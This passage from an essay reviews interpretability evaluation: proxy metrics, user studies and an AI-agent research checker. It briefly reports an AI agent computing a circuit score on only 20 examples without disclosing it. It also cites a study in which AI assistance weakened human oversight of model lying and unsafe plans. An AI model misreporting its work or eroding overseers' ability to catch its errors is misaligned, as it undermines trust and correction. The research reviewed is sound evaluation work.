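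The two sides therefore agree more about what understanding is than about who has to show it. In a circuit paper, the researchers who propose the mechanism usually make the predictions themselves. Tan would give the explanation to someone else and see whether that person can use it to predict anything. This demand is sensible if the researchers say they have made the model understandable, but less compelling if they claim only to have found a mechanism, because the mechanism is there whether or not anyone else can follow the description.

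### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues take a position between these two. They want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it is actionable, meaning that its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. A proposal should specify exactly what to do, and someone should have tested whether it works.

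Like Tan, they think an accurate description of the model is not enough. They also criticize their own field, citing a benchmark on which prompting or fine-tuning a model often steered it better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

Unlike Tan, they match the test to how an explanation will be used. When a developer uses a finding to change a model, the test is whether the change beats prompting and fine-tuning, carries over to other settings, and leaves unrelated abilities intact. None of this requires a user study. They say researchers will typically need experiments with people when a clinician uses an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, because explanations do not reliably improve performance. For regulators, the test is whether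 a method makes oversight more feasible or cheaper.

This is a better guide than a blanket rule in either direction because it settles most of the cases above. It is less helpful with pure science. Orgad and colleagues discuss the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They reply that they do not expect all work to be actionable immediately, but that the field should keep track of what its findings make possible.

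Barez and colleagues combine the two approaches differently, by asking researchers to report both. Their survey recommends five kinds of measurement, four of which use only the model. They cover whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, whether results are stable, and whether the identified parts cause the behaviour. The fifth concerns people, and one of its measures is the gain in human predictions:

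- explanation utility = share of correct predictions about the model with the explanation − share without it

If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 72% with it, the explanation's utility is 12 percentage points. As with the hotel classifier, that gain may not help them spot the model's errors. The survey also suggests measuring whether explanations help people fix errors, which is closer to what Tan asks for. But it warns that human studies are expensive, and that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor.

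### Tan's test with an AI reader

Tan has also worked on evaluating interpretability without ordinary users. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that checks mechanistic interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. Its checklist covers coherence (whether the conclusions follow from the results), reproducibility (whether the code runs and gives the same results again), and generalizability (whether the findings hold in new cases).

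The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten by repeating published studies and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors judged the outputs using the same checklist as the system, with one judge per output, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges missed. The judges took 2.2 hours per output on average, while the system usually took less than about an hour.

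Some of the additional failures are easy to verify, such as a circuit score that an agent calculated on only the first 20 examples without saying so. But the total of 51 depends partly on how the researchers counted. They ran the system three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, whereas each human judge had one attempt. The judges rated the system's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating a tool they had helped create.

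The generalizability test is closest to Tan's earlier concerns. An AI agent reads the research and tries to use the finding to predict what will happen with a new model or input, then runs an experiment to check. For the Mary and John circuit, the agent might look for heads in another model that do the same copying. Bai and colleagues describe this as a measure of whether one can learn something from the research, though in a study by Chen and colleagues a person, rather than an AI agent, would have to do the learning.

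The test is lenient, since the agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset and needs only one example that works. Sometimes the agent checked only whether the early layers of a new model played the same general role, a check the human judges considered too weak. Bai and colleagues say that passing does not guarantee a result transfers.

This is consistent with the view that explanations need testing on people, because the two projects ask different questions. Chen and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps someone judge a hotel review or a diagnosis. Bai and colleagues ask whether a research claim about a model's internals is sound. They judge that by whether the code works and the predictions are correct, so they don't need to test it on travellers or patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim's principle that the test should match the claim supports both approaches. Bai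 and colleagues also want human reviewers to keep judging novelty and importance, and note that the judges caught 20 failures that the system missed.

A conflict would arise only if someone used the AI reader's success as evidence that people understand the finding. An AI agent can work through thousands of lines of code, and its training data may include the original paper, as Haklay and colleagues found with the Mary and John circuit. As a measure of human understanding, its score is a proxy metric like any other. Researchers could validate it by testing whether the findings that help the agent predict new cases also help people predict them.

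## What experiments with people show

Experiments with people can check whether inexpensive tests predict real benefit, whether someone who decides better with an explanation has understood anything, and whether user studies are reliable enough to be the standard for judging explanations. Tan and the model-centred researchers disagree on these points. Many of the experiments date from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and tested text and image classifiers or simulated AIs.

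### Do easier tests predict better decisions?

In a 2020 study, Buçinca and colleagues compared the proxy task of predicting a simulated AI's answer with the real task of judging a meal's fat content. Both tasks used the same 24 photographs, and the AI was wrong about six of them. It explained half its answers by showing four similar meals and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

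The 183 participants in the proxy task, who also saw the true fat content, were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. But 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar plates for judging real meals. Of the 102 participants in the real task, 65 had the AI's recommendations and explanations, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists.

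A designer who followed the preferences of people doing the real task would therefore have chosen the version that let more errors through. The proxy task did not reveal this difference either, although it correctly suggested that the two versions would tie on overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is that people must make the effort to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but can skip it when making their own decision.

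Both the proxy task and the preference ratings relied on people, so these results are evidence against weak user studies as much as against tests without people. The experiments did not directly test faithfulness scores.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's labels. Their 1,150 participants studied images with the classifier's labels, in most cases with heatmaps of the important regions, and then predicted its labels for new images without heatmaps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. After three rounds of training, people who had seen heatmaps from the best method predicted its labels correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. But none of the six heatmap methods helped people predict how a classifier would label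 two kinds of fox.

Colin and colleagues then scored each method by deleting the pixels it marked as important. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. The researchers suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. Someone who knows that an animal's ears mattered still can't tell whether pointed or round ears count towards the label.

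The six methods also differed in other ways, such as how cluttered their heatmaps looked, so faithfulness may not explain the results. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by varying faithfulness alone. They invented an AI that sorted wavy lines by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The peak or valley was hard to find among similar random bumps. The researchers placed a heatmap so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 lines at one of these levels, with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

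Average accuracy at the four levels was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two levels was inconclusive. The bottom two were practically the same, and nobody at those levels scored above 75%. This is good evidence for the model-centred side, because people learned almost nothing about the AI from explanations that were too unfaithful. But perfect faithfulness was not enough, since many of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps stayed near chance, and only 14 could name the real pattern afterwards.

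Both experiments measured how well people predict a model, which is a proxy task. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right by design, so people had no errors to catch. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, came closer to real decisions by asking 320 people whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. The highest correlation between people's accuracy and any of three automatic scores for the heatmaps was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. However, the scores measured whether a heatmap overlapped a box drawn by a person around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

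None of these experiments compares deletion scores with the accuracy of people's own decisions, so the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for is still missing.

### Understanding the machine or following it

Measuring real decisions has its own difficulty, as Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment with hotel reviews illustrates. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights.

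| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and predicted label | 61.9% |
| Review, predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, predicted label and the machine's accuracy | 74.6% |
| Machine alone | 87% |

Showing people the heatmap along with the machine's label raised their accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the label alone. But the machine was right 87% of the time, so anyone who followed it more often would score higher, even without understanding anything. People who saw the heatmap followed the machine 78.7% of the time. If they had chosen at random which predictions to follow, they would have been right about 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of the time, where the second term covers the wrong predictions they overruled. Their actual accuracy was only slightly higher.

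Lai and Tan also tried highlighting random words. People then followed the machine 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than with the label alone. With the real heatmap they followed it 78.7% of the time, which Lai and Tan take as a sign that people got something from the real weights. That may be true, but there is little evidence that people knew when to follow the machine. With the real heatmap, they followed correct predictions only slightly more often than incorrect ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

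Participants followed the machine more when they were told it was right only 50% of the time than when they were told nothing. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant 5 out of 10 times.

Other experiments have included similar placebos. Nguyen and colleagues showed some people heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On ordinary photographs, these people judged the labels more accurately than an automatic rule that accepted every label above a set confidence, by about as much as people shown real explanations did. Colin and colleagues' placebo heatmaps gave no clear benefit, because participants had to predict the classifier's answers and the placebo contained no information about those answers. One advantage of a proxy task over a real decision is therefore that people can't do well at it just by agreeing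 with the machine.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that most earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used AIs far more accurate than people, so people could do better by following the AI. They chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In these cases, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

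### What people already know

Tan's later work with Chen and colleagues looked at how people's own intuitions affect their decisions. In their income experiment, 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw that person's age and education, a made-up model's prediction, and which of the two features the model relied on. The researchers hid the features' names from 106 participants, who agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the others.

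The direction of this result is unsurprising, because half of the predictions went against common beliefs about income, such as a low income for a young person with a master's degree. Only people who could read the feature names had a reason to reject those predictions.

A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation among the 70 people who said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with a prediction 90.71% of the time when the explanation cited education, and 83.57% of the time when the same prediction came with an explanation that cited age in a way that contradicted their beliefs. When the model predicted the opposite of what they expected, agreement fell to 25% or less. So the explanation affected people's judgement, but the prediction mattered far more.

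Chen and colleagues invented the profiles and measured whether people agreed rather than whether their answers were correct, so the experiment can't show that intuition improved decisions. They acknowledge that it does not directly validate their theorems.

Nguyen and colleagues' results with dogs are more informative about accuracy. With photographs of everyday things, people and the classifier together did better than the automatic rule. With dog breeds, which most people know little about, people who saw confidence scores did worse than the rule, whether or not they also saw heatmaps. This is what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument.

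One kind of explanation did help with dogs. People who saw three similar photographs of the predicted breed were right 82.9% of the time, against 81.1% for the rule. The theorem that explanations from the model alone add nothing doesn't cover these photographs, because they come with known labels. But the gain was small, and on a harder mix that included images altered to fool the classifier, people with the photographs were right 57.2% of the time, against 61.7% for people with only a confidence score.

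### Over-reliance on language models

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Each human answer came from a committee of three. Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet, one of the models tested, was right 65.3% of the time. They often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

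The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in answers that people could edit.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet's three answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, Gemini's divided questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
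| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy but made people much worse at correcting its errors. The average alone would have made this look like a success. Sonnet's reasons also did little to help people choose between its answers. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

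Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Because the help also included suggested answers, the effect of the reasons can't be isolated. Still, the pattern is similar to the one with hotel reviews, and it matters more here because oversight is meant to catch the model's mistakes.

### Are user studies reliable enough to be the standard?

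Ma and colleagues used their OpenHEXAI framework to compare four feature attribution methods under identical conditions. They tested LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The last two estimate a feature's importance from how the model's output responds to changes in the input. The 371 participants judged either credit applicants from a German dataset or defendants from a dataset on reoffending. Each experimental group had about 30 people, and each person judged 20 cases.

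| | Credit | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| AI alone | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| People with AI prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| With LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| With SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| With SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| With integrated gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |

On the credit task, people with SHAP beat both the AI and people working alone, which is called complementary performance. They can't have done this just by following the AI, because always following it would have scored about 67.5%. The reported rates imply that people with SHAP overruled a wrong prediction in about 12.7% of cases and a correct one in 4.4%. SHAP may have prompted them to use knowledge they would not otherwise have applied. But Ma and colleagues did not measure what participants knew, so they can't confirm this or explain why people did slightly worse with LIME than with the prediction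 alone.

On reoffending, no method beat the AI, and LIME did slightly better than SHAP. Some of this is probably noise. Baer and colleagues calculated that with 50 people per group and 20 cases each, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. If Ma and colleagues' participants varied as much, groups of 30 would need a difference of about 11 points for the same chance. SHAP's lead over LIME on credit is larger than that, but on reoffending the four methods are within about five points of each other, which is too close for an experiment of this size to rank them.

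Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. On the credit task, they gave LIME the highest trust rating, 3.57 out of 5, and integrated gradients the lowest, 2.90, although integrated gradients produced the second-highest accuracy.

Even reading the results correctly can be difficult, because a paper's text and tables may disagree. Ma and colleagues write that SHAP led to the least over-reliance (accepting a wrong prediction) on the credit dataset and the most on the reoffending dataset. In their table, integrated gradients had the lowest rate on credit (16.8% of decisions, against 19.8% for SHAP), and SmoothGrad had the highest on reoffending. They also write that LIME made decisions fairer on both datasets, but their table shows that on credit it widened the average gap in error rates between men and women from 11.8 to 17.4 percentage points.

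These problems are common. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, far more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found with their narrower search. The studies' participants and settings bore little resemblance to real ones. Most of the studies were also hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, or lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation. OpenHEXAI, for instance, had good baselines but no placebo, so it can't show how much of SHAP's benefit came from the actual scores.

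Most participants in the experiments described here were online workers. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers, who were right 76.7% of the time with similar photographs and 68.0% with heatmaps, but groups of five and six are too small to support firm conclusions.

Pičulin and colleagues conclude that the field needs better user studies and should rely less on tests without people. A deletion score can't replace even a noisy user study, because it measures something else, though a defender of proxy metrics could argue that it produces the same result each time someone runs it on the same model and data. Researchers also know how to fix the faults that Pičulin and colleagues list, by using larger groups, placebos and plans published in advance. Baer and colleagues used larger groups and published their plan in advance, on a budget of £3 per participant.

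A harder problem is that experiments usually show people the explanation and ask them to decide straight away. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), which draws on a survey of practitioners, reports that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them. An explanation could therefore do well in a careful experiment and still make no difference in a bank or a hospital because nobody there reads it.
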